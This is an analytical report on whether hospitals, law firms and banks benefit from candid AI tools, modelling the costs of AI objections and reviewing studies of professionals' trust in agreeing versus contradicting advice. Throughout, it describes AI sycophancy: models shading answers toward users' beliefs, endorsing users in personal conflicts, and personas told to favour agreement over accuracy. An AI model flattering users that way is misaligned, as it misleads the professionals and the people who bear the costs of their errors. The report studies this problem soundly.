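# Enterprise buyers and individual professionals as customers for candid AI

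## Who buys the AI, who uses it and who pays for its mistakes

Hospitals, law firms and banks license artificial intelligence (AI) tools for their professional staff. Many of these tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they summarise patients' notes, search case law, draft memos or check valuations. They are valuable partly because they save time and partly because they catch mistakes. To catch a mistake, a tool has to contradict the person who made it, but language models have a well-documented tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe.

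An employer that pays for its staff's mistakes has an obvious reason to want a tool that points them out. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks selling to enterprises aligns the company's incentives on safety with its customers', whereas consumer businesses tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers. Anthropic's own post, *Claude is a space to think*, adds that time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of help, since the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from enterprise contracts and subscriptions, so it is defending its own business model. Amodei was talking about safety in general, but his argument also applies to candour as long as the customer who pays for errors is the person being contradicted, though in a large organisation those are usually different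 people.

### Three roles

The *buyer* is the organisation that chooses and pays for the AI tool. The *user* is the professional who works with it, whether or not they chose it. The third role is bearing the consequences when the work is wrong, and several parties often share it.

| Professional | Buyer | User | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | Hospital | Doctor | Mostly insurers and the hospital; the patient, where insurance runs out; the doctor, in standing |
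| Law-firm associate | Law firm | Associate | The firm and its client; the associate, in standing |
| Bank analyst | Bank | Analyst | The bank and its clients; the analyst, in bonus and prospects |
| Solo practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner | The practitioner, less whatever insurance covers; the client |

Most American doctors are in the first row or close to it. According to the Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions*, hospitals employed 59.7% of US physicians on 1 January 2026, and other companies, such as private equity firms and health insurers, employed another 22.3%. The American Medical Association's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* gives lower hospital figures for 2024, with 34.5% of physicians in hospital-owned practices and 12.2% directly employed by or contracted with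 a hospital. On either count, a hospital probably signs the software contract for roughly half of the country's doctors.

The contract between the buyer and the vendor helps settle who pays for the AI's mistakes. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a buyer's market in which developers compete for hospital contracts. They advise hospitals to use this leverage to bargain for terms that make the developer cover errors in the model's output, while the hospital covers errors that come from poor deployment or misuse. Individual doctors do not normally take part in these negotiations. Terms can also favor the vendor. One lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) that many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendation and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability.

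The associate's position is much like the doctor's, but an equity partner at the firm is both a user and a part-owner of the buyer. A bank analyst may be even further from the purchase. Kahn reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. In that case, institutions were influencing their supplier's choice of AI supplier. Banks' internal errors leave less of a public record than malpractice suits or court filings do, so the analyst's row in the table is based more on how employment generally works than on documented cases.

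When professional work goes wrong, the employer and its insurer usually lose damages and clients, while the professional risks a licence, a job or a reputation. *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* (Silver, Hyman and colleagues, 2015) examined 12,383 large paid malpractice claims against Texas physicians that closed between 1988 and 2005. Leaving deductibles aside, the physicians paid anything from their own pockets in only 77 of them, or about 0.6%. Insurers paid nearly all the rest, and patients whose losses exceeded the policy limit rarely recovered the difference. In law, the firm Gordon Rees paid more than $55,000 in attorney fees after its filings cited cases that an AI had invented. The judge reprimanded the lawyer but imposed no further sanction on the firm, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. The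 firm has over 1,600 lawyers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025), so the fees came to roughly $34 per lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who said he was resigning over fabricated quotes in an AI-produced brief. Courts sometimes make individuals pay too. A federal judge in Arizona made two lawyers jointly liable with their firms for the other side's fees, as Mealey's reported in *Employment Lawyers, Firms On Hook For Attorney Fees After Fake Citations, Quotes* (2026).

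### Candour, sycophancy and two ways of misusing advice

A *candid AI* reports what its evidence supports, including when that evidence contradicts the user or is too weak to support an answer. For example, a candid tool for reading chest scans would report that a scan does not support the diagnosis in a doctor's draft note, or that the image is too poor to confirm or rule out the diagnosis.

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, without new evidence. For answers that are estimates, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) defines a sycophantic answer as one that is closer to the user's starting belief than the AI's own best estimate is. Suppose an analyst thinks a company is worth $100 million. If the AI's best estimate, after taking her view into account, is $70 million but it reports $90 million,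 its answer is sycophantic by $20 million, even though it disagrees with her.

Other researchers use the word more loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to everything from giving in on a factual point to praising the user's character. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. This matters to buyers because, as Ye and colleagues note, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while one that tests social validation and framing ranked it the least. A law firm mostly needs to know whether a model gives way on facts. If a tool calls a brief "excellent" but then lists the three overruled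 precedents it cites, the praise is annoying but the lawyer still learns about the errors. Bays (2026), in *Cross-Examining Your AI*, an article for Oklahoma lawyers, concentrates on the same danger, that an AI will confirm an assumption in the lawyer's question whether or not the law supports it.

An employer benefits from candid AI only if the professional uses its candour well. An *objection* is an AI output that contradicts a judgement the professional has already formed, and *heeding* it means changing the decision in response. Professionals can misjudge AI advice in two ways. *Automation bias* is accepting an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Mello and Guha describe an apparent example from a lawsuit, in which physicians followed cardiac screening software that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects,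 and the patient died weeks later. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or discounting AI advice that is better than one's own judgement, as when a law firm associate dismisses a correct warning that a case is no longer good law because he remembers citing it last year.

### The agency problem

Economists call it an *agency problem* when one party acts for another but does not bear the full consequences. For example, an analyst might leave a flattering valuation unchecked because checking it would take her evening and the bank would bear the loss from a mistake.

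*Career concerns*, a professional's interest in appearing competent, can make the problem worse, since a visible correction may hurt the professional's reputation even when it improves the work. The way employers assign blame can also make it worse. Cheng and Reshidi point out that if users answer for an error only when the AI's advice led them away from the status quo, the answers worth checking are those that contradict what they already thought. Under that rule, an AI that disagrees with its users makes more work for them than one that agrees.

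The effort a task takes can set a worker's interests against the organisation's, even without any rule for sharing losses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a worker who can either do a task at some private cost in effort or delegate it to an AI. The worker delegates whenever the organisation's expected loss is no greater than the effort saved, and so hands over some tasks on which the organisation expects to lose. A written rule may do little about this, as a New York lawyer's sanctions case shows. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that the lawyer, Sanders, admitted he had negligently failed to verify AI-assisted research and had broken his firm's policy, which required lawyers to make the effort of reviewing and confirming such work.

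### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Professionals at one firm write 1,000 opinions, of which 100 are wrong. The AI objects to 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so 64% of its 125 objections are correct. The professionals heed half of the correct objections, which averts 40 errors. If each error costs $10,000, this saves $400,000.

If the professionals bear 5% of the cost of errors, their share of the saving is $20,000. But each objection, right or wrong, costs them $200 in time and standing, so 125 objections cost them $25,000. They would be $5,000 better off with a tool that never objects, so they prefer it. The firm bears the other 95% of error costs and gains $380,000, before paying for the tool.

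The break-even share is the share of error costs at which the professionals stop minding. It solves

share × $400,000 = $25,000,

which gives 6.25%. More generally, write *c* for the personal cost of an objection, *p* for the fraction of objections that are correct, *h* for the fraction of correct ones that professionals heed, and *L* for the cost of an error. The average objection averts *h* × *p* × *L* of loss, here $3,200, so

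break-even share = *c* / (*h* × *p* × *L*) = 200 / (0.5 × 0.64 × 10,000) = 6.25%.

The break-even share of losses depends on how an objection's cost to the person who receives it compares with the loss it averts on average, not on the number of opinions. If the AI raised no false alarms and made only its 80 correct objections, that share would fall from 6.25% to 4%, and professionals who bear 5% of losses would want the objections. If equity partners split losses equally and carry no insurance, each bears at least the current 6.25% only in a firm of 16 partners or fewer.

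A solo practitioner who bears all the consequences loses $200 worth of time and pride per objection but avoids $3,200 in losses, for a net gain of $375,000 over the same 1,000 opinions. Insurance weakens this incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it, since a practitioner whose policy covers 90% of each loss still bears the other 10%.

One study seems to conflict with the finding that bearing the consequences of mistakes makes people want correction. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 US cases, up to October 2025, in which lawyers' filings contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The count cannot show that solo lawyers err more often than others, because it doesn't include how many filings they make or how many of them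 use AI. Pfefferkorn also points to crowded caseloads and thin support. A solo lawyer can badly want objections and still have a tool that doesn't raise them and no colleague nearby who will.

The firm's gain, meanwhile, depends heavily on heeding. The table repeats the example with professionals who heed only a tenth of the correct objections.

| | Professionals heed half | Professionals heed a tenth |
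|---|---|---|
| Errors averted | 40 | 8 |
| Loss averted | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Firm's gain (95%) | $380,000 | $76,000 |
| Professionals' gain (5%) | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Personal cost of 125 objections | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Professionals' net result | −$5,000 | −$21,000 |
| Break-even share | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| Net gain if one person bears everything | $375,000 | $55,000 |

The firm loses four-fifths of its benefit although the AI is as candid as before. The professionals also dislike the tool more, since they sit through the same 125 objections and get less from them. Heeding more objections is not always better, though, and the example assumes that nobody gives in to a mistaken one. If the professionals also changed half of the 45 sound opinions for the worse, they would create 22.5 new errors on average, the net saving would drop to $175,000, and the break-even share would rise to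 about 14%.

How well this describes real workplaces depends partly on the personal cost of an objection, which may be the least certain quantity. If an objection cost $160 instead of $200, the professionals in the example would be indifferent. If the firm absorbed half of the $200 because the time is working time anyway, they would want the candid tool. It also depends on the share of error costs they bear, in standing as well as money. They break even at an expected personal loss of $625 per error. The Texas malpractice payments suggest that few doctors come near that in cash, but fear of a public reprimand could take a lawyer well past it.

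The second quantity is how strongly professionals prefer agreement. In the example, this preference is calculated from costs, but real professionals may enjoy agreement for its own sake, or may value being right more than the cost calculation implies. Only their choices and ratings can show which. The third is how often professionals heed candid advice, which determines how much an employer gets from paying for candour.

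## Whether professionals prefer AI that agrees with them

Professionals trust an AI's recommendation more when it matches what they already think, at least in the few occupations where researchers have tested this. It is less clear whether they would choose an agreeable tool over a candid one, because most evidence on satisfaction and choice comes from the general public.

### Psychologists, police officers and pathologists

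In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave written cases to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew triage well. Each case came with a mock AI system's assessment and its triage recommendation on how urgently the patient needed care and what kind. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept a recommendation when it matched their own initial diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. If the same thing happens at work, senior staff will be the least receptive to an AI's objections, even though their decisions often matter most. Some of the sceptics may have had good reason to trust their own judgement, though people who claim expertise don't always have it.

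Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, ran a similar experiment with Dutch police officers. They invited about 400 street-level officers, of whom 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places for the officer to go. The researchers had already interviewed other officers to learn which place they would favour from experience. In the robbery, for example, it was the place near the highway, because such robbers almost always flee by fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the favoured place and whether it gave a one-sentence explanation.

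The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI contradicts police experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| AI matches police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |

A match raised trust by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect is real but not large, and officers still rated their trust in contradictory advice above the middle of the scale. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, though a modest benefit is still possible (interval −0.13 to 0.40). The explanations were very short. In the robbery, the reason given for the unexpected location was that suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town, which an officer who knew the area might already have considered.

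The design has two weaknesses, which may bias the result in opposite directions. Officers did not record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so anyone who disagreed with the interviewed colleagues was counted in the wrong group, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. Among officers who received no explanation, those with matching advice also reported more trust in technology generally. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups, although Selten and colleagues suspect that the advice itself may have caused the difference in general trust.

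Officers who trusted the AI more were only slightly more likely to follow its recommendations. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer went where the AI recommended by about 28%. The 0.38 points of trust that came from a matching recommendation would therefore raise the odds by only about 10%, enough to move an officer from following the AI half the time to following it 52% of the time. The reported tests do not directly measure how much more often officers followed a matching recommendation, and officers may go to the place they already favoured whatever they think of the AI.

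Agreement is most dangerous when the professional and the AI make the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. They aligned more closely with the AI's advice when it matched their own flawed judgement, though time pressure appeared to weaken the effect. Health Education England's guide for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, defines confirmation bias as uncritically accepting AI-derived information that agrees with the clinician's intuition, and rejection bias as dismissing a contrary recommendation without due consideration. By these definitions, a clinician who trusts agreement more than disagreement is biased only if they accept or dismiss the AI's advice without thinking it through.

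### Objections from a machine

Some of the resistance to an AI's objections may come from people giving less weight to a machine than to a colleague, rather than from a dislike of disagreement. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Man Versus Machine* with auditors, who judge whether the estimates in a client's accounts are reasonable. Some auditors received evidence against the client's estimate from their firm's AI system, and others from a human specialist. Those who heard from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate, particularly when the client had built it from relatively objective inputs.

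The experiment shows that a firm can lose part of the value of a warning by delivering it through software. This is especially awkward for audit firms, because clients would usually rather hear that their figures are fine. The experiment does not show that auditors themselves dislike being contradicted, because the judgement being challenged was the client's.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar discount among some doctors. The researchers showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. As with the psychologists, the discount appeared among those who had, or thought they had, the most expertise. Their scepticism may not have protected them,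 however, because inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it carried.

### How the public rates agreeable AI

The best-known evidence that people like an AI to take their side is about personal quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing version rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher. They also had more trust in its ability and integrity.

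These differences look moderate given how far apart the two versions were. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A candid AI would do neither by default. It would sometimes tell users that they were right and sometimes that it could not judge from one side of the story. The experiments had no neutral version, though Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they don't directly show that people prefer sycophancy to candour.

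Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, partly filled this gap by including an ordinary assistant. They tested one language model as a baseline with no extra instructions and with three personas set by standing instructions. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was told to be supportive and disagree only very gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

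Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the personas. On five-point scales, people rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. These gaps are larger than those in the police study, even though the scale is shorter. Yet neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the baseline, which was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views about 72% of the time on one benchmark where an even-handed model would score 50%.

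The objective persona's poor ratings are limited evidence of how law firms or hospitals would respond to candid AI. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to the tone, which a vendor could change without making the tool less candid. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so participants gained nothing by accepting criticism. A lawyer who learns before a hearing that her main precedent is no longer good law may be uncomfortable, but she can still revise her argument.

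In Naveed and Fain's second study, which was closer to office work, 198 people used the personas to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. Even in this setting, candour had no visible benefit that would give users a reason to prefer it. The emails were short complaints to a shop and a property manager, and more difficult work might have given the objective persona more to correct.

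In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked whether people want more sycophancy than they already get. Their 1,510 participants, recruited to resemble the American adult population, each worked on ten of 30 decision problems, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then discussed some problems with an ordinary chatbot and others with a chatbot told to make them feel confident in their leaning, and had no chat about the rest. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

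Participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. The underlying model mattered more. People found GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were about five percentage points more likely to want it again. They were also more eager to consult an AI on problems with a correct answer, and many professional questions have one.

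The three sets of results are consistent if approval rises with sycophancy up to about the level of an ordinary chatbot and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do with one that condemned them. Naveed and Fain found lower approval below the ordinary level and no gain above it, and Conlon and Schwardmann found a tiny drop above it. Ordinary chatbots already favour the user's view. When Conlon and Schwardmann put the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, every one raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. A hospital that wants candour is asking its vendor to go below the ordinary level, where Naveed and Fain's participants marked the assistant down. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic chatbot, so their reassuring result bears on whether vendors have reason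 to increase sycophancy, and is little evidence of whether users would welcome less of it.

### Trust, satisfaction, acceptance and choice

The researchers measured four different things, so their findings shouldn't be merged into a single claim that people prefer agreeable AI. Trust is a belief that the AI is reliable. Satisfaction is how much someone liked the exchange. Acceptance means acting on the advice. Choice means picking one tool over another, or at least intending to return to it.

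| | Measured in professionals | Measured in the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Psychologists and police officers; radiologists and other physicians rated the quality of advice | Cheng and colleagues; Naveed and Fain |
| Satisfaction | Not in these studies | Naveed and Fain; Conlon and Schwardmann, as enjoyment |
| Acceptance | Psychologists, police officers, pathologists and auditors | Conlon and Schwardmann, in decisions; Naveed and Fain, in opinions |
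| Choice of tool | Not in these studies | Cheng and colleagues, as a stated intention; Conlon and Schwardmann, as a choice that could take effect |

The studies of professionals provide evidence about acceptance but almost none about satisfaction or choice, and none of the experiments offered participants two tools and asked which they would keep. This is a central gap in the argument about enterprise buyers. An employer's benefit from candour depends on whether professionals accept it, but the pressure on vendors to build agreeable AI comes more from users' satisfaction and choice, especially where a vendor trains its models on users' ratings.

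It is also unsafe to infer how much a reply influences people from how highly they rate it. In an experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues attributed the same replies to either a person or an AI. Participants who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted it more, but it influenced their view of the conflict no more than a reply attributed to an AI did. Like the radiologists, participants were swayed by a source they rated lower.

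In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people liked the objective persona less but changed their opinion ratings nearly as often with it, in 36% of discussions, against 38% for the baseline and 39% for the hard-sycophantic persona. The objective persona also seemed to make people less sure of themselves. Confidence fell in 13.9% of its discussions and 3.6% of the baseline's, although the overall difference across the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. An employer might welcome a drop in confidence if it leads someone to check a doubtful answer before signing it, but the user may give the AI a lower satisfaction rating because of it.

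Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence on choice, because their participants knew that their answer might determine which chatbot they got later. But the stakes were small. The study put one of these choices into effect for only 1% of participants, who then had a few minutes' conversation about a problem they had never seen before. An analyst uses a tool many times a week, and its objections concern work with her name on it. Her career concerns could make her less tolerant of contradiction than someone deciding how to split a hypothetical budget between milk and juice. Her experience could also make her quicker to notice when a tool has saved her from a mistake. The experiments with the public cannot show which effect is stronger.

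### Discounting flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's most surprising result was that talking to the ordinary, sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive people further apart. Participants' accuracy on problems with a correct answer also improved modestly. The more sycophantic chatbot produced no significant movement either way.

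Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users know that the AI flatters them and adjust for it. Suppose two analysts value the same company, one at $120 million and the other at $80 million. The AI's evidence suggests $100 million, but it moves its answer $10 million towards the estimate of whoever is asking, reporting $110 million to the first analyst and $90 million to the second. Each analyst gives the AI's evidence the same weight as her own estimate.

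If both analysts expect the shading, they subtract it, recover the figure of $100 million and settle on $110 million and $90 million. The gap between them shrinks from $40 million to $20 million, exactly as it would have done with a candid AI. If they take the answers at face value, they settle on $115 million and $85 million. They still move closer together, but by only half as much. In general,

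change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (*β* − *b*) − *D*],

where *w* is the weight that users put on the AI's evidence, *β* is the amount of shading, *b* is the amount they expect and *D* is the original gap. For the analysts who expect no shading, this gives 0.5 × [2 × (10 − 0) − 40] = −10, a narrowing of $10 million.

By the same formula, flattery pushes people further apart only if the unexpected part of the shading exceeds half the original gap, or $20 million here. The AI would have to give the first analyst a figure above her own $120 million. Smaller unexpected shading would slow the analysts' correction without pushing them further apart.

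Flattery still has a cost when users correct for it perfectly on average. If an analyst doesn't know how much shading to expect on a given day, she cannot tell how much of the answer is evidence, and she should put less weight on it. In the model, the weight is

*w* = *U* / (*U* + *A* + *S*),

where *U* is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the user's own estimate, *A* is the variance of the error in the AI's evidence and *S* is the variance of its shading. When *U* and *A* are equal and the shading is predictable, the weight is a half. If the shading is as uncertain as the other two, the weight falls to a third, and the analysts' gap narrows by about $13 million instead of $20 million. A bank might therefore prefer a tool with a steady, known bias to one whose bias changes with every update.

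The experiment offers some support for the model. A chatbot that was more sycophantic than people were used to reduced the convergence, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as expected if people learn from experience what to discount. But frequent users may differ in other ways. They also found the chatbots more useful and may have paid more attention to them. The participants also had little reason to defend leanings they had only just formed, whereas a doctor who has already told a patient the diagnosis has more reason to defend it.

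The model also assumes that the user can recover the AI's evidence from its answer. That is plausible for a valuation, which the AI can shift partway toward the user's own estimate. It is much less plausible for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. If an AI detects a fracture but agrees with the doctor that there is none, its answer looks the same as honest agreement, so she cannot correct for its bias.

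### When trusting agreement is reasonable

The professionals in the experiments may have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who is usually right has good reason to think that a source that agrees with her is right too. As an example with invented figures, suppose a doctor makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 900 right, while a candid AI gets 800 of the same cases right, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will agree with 720 of her correct diagnoses and 20 of her wrong ones, and disagree with the other 180 correct ones and 80 wrong ones.

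So the AI is right in 720 of the 740 cases where it agrees with her (97%), but in only 80 of the 260 where it objects (31%). A doctor who trusts the AI's agreement far more than its objections is applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, and she should usually keep her own diagnosis when the AI objects. If she were right only 60% of the time, the same AI's objections would be correct 73% of the time, and she should follow them.

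On this reading, the police officers and the psychologists may not have been biased. The officers' instinct about highways presumably came from experience, and the psychologists who claimed more expertise had reason to be more sceptical of contrary advice if they really were more accurate. Even the pathologists who leaned towards advice that repeated their mistakes could have been reasoning sensibly, since they did not know they were mistaken. To tell good reasoning from bias, researchers would have to measure how often each professional and the AI are right, and check whether professionals' trust in the AI depends on accuracy or just on their own self-confidence.

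The explanation works less well for the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. Two people in a quarrel usually can't both be right, so a person's feeling of being right is weak evidence that they are. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, and they still gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

It also fails if the AI is sycophantic, because its agreement no longer provides independent evidence. The next table compares the candid AI with one that drops a random half of its objections and one that always agrees.

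| | Candid AI | Drops half its objections | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections per 1,000 diagnoses | 260 | 130 | 0 |
| Doctor's errors it points out | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| How often the doctor is right when it agrees | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| How often its final answer is right | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The last row shows a problem with judging a tool by its track record. The AI that always agrees is right whenever the doctor is, which is 90% of the time, so it scores higher than the candid one even though it catches none of her errors. A doctor who accurately tallied how often each tool was right would pick the worst one. The ranking would reverse if the candid AI were more accurate than she is, but a professional who believes she is the better judge will not expect that. Users may also fail to notice that an AI is sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic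 AI as "objective" or "fair".

Even when the doctor is right to trust her own judgement over the AI's, she shouldn't ignore the AI. After the candid AI objects, the chance that her diagnosis is wrong rises from 10% to 31%. At $10,000 per error, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is about $3,100, so the hospital would want her to take a second look if it cost $200 and was sure to reveal any mistake. But a doctor who bears 5% of the loss has only about $150 at stake, less than the second look would cost, so she is better off leaving the diagnosis alone. Training her to recognise confirmation bias would not change that, because her reasoning is sound.

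## What a professional stands to lose when AI contradicts them

The earlier example priced each objection at $200 in time and standing. The time is easy to account for, since someone has to reopen the file. The loss of standing depends on who sees how the professional responds. Colleagues may think less of a doctor for deferring to software, but a jury may think less of the doctor for refusing to.

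### Being seen to switch

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people fear looking dependent on AI. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurry photographs each into 16 categories. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch if the two differed. A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and Almog would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

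Workers switched their answers on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. On images where they and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to overrule the AI. Almog reproduced the loss in accuracy almost exactly by cancelling a random 14% of the unwatched workers' switches.

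The workers gave up this accuracy even though the specialist could see their accuracy and was told to consider only who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. Some workers also learned that the specialist already knew about their good track records, but this made no difference.

To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let each of them choose one compliment for their public profile. The share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" over effort or skill was 11.9% when the feedback would not mention their use of AI and 25.8% when it would. Almog had also reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may explain some of the difference.

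The workers' fears were realistic, judging by how they scored each other. Almog later asked 93 of them to score 20 profiles, with pay that depended on how accurately the people they favoured later performed. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. There is some logic to this penalty, because if two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched more probably started with worse answers. That would matter to an employer hiring for work without AI, but these evaluators were choosing people for work with it.

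In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below *κ*, the AI's reliability. If the evaluator penalises switching, this threshold falls to *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty measured in units of accuracy. With an AI that is 85% reliable and the workers' own penalty of 0.36, the threshold is 49%. A worker who is 60% sure of her answer would keep it, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

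Reputation still explains only a minority of the refusals. Unwatched workers kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements with the AI, although none of them, working without help, was as accurate as the AI. Being watched raised that share to 44%.

Embarrassment seems to matter even when no money depends on it. In a companion experiment, Almog (2025, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*) gave 220 people the same kind of task, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy and chance. Everyone then had a short video call to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with the average. That group used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and was 2.7 points less accurate, to avoid looking reliant in front of someone they had no reason to meet again.

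Freelancers labelling photographs risk little reputation on any one answer, whereas tennis umpires can be wrong in front of a stadium. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a screen would show where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' initial calls in 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it. When balls landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, umpires mistakenly called them "in" about 25% of the time without review and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When balls landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review.

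Umpires probably began making more mistaken "in" calls because those are simpler to correct. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Dislike of being overruled can't be the whole explanation, because umpires were making more of the mistake that was more likely to be overturned. On balls near the line, the review system corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls.

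Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events observed under both systems, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The umpires also had to accept corrections, so the study is not evidence about whether experts heed corrections they are free to ignore. It does suggest that experts may change their first judgements to avoid an unpleasant correction later. A hospital that tracks only how radiologists respond to objections would miss such a change, for example if they began to write vaguer reports that an AI could not easily contradict. Overall, though, the umpires' initial calls were no less accurate under review.

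### Why giving way can look like weakness

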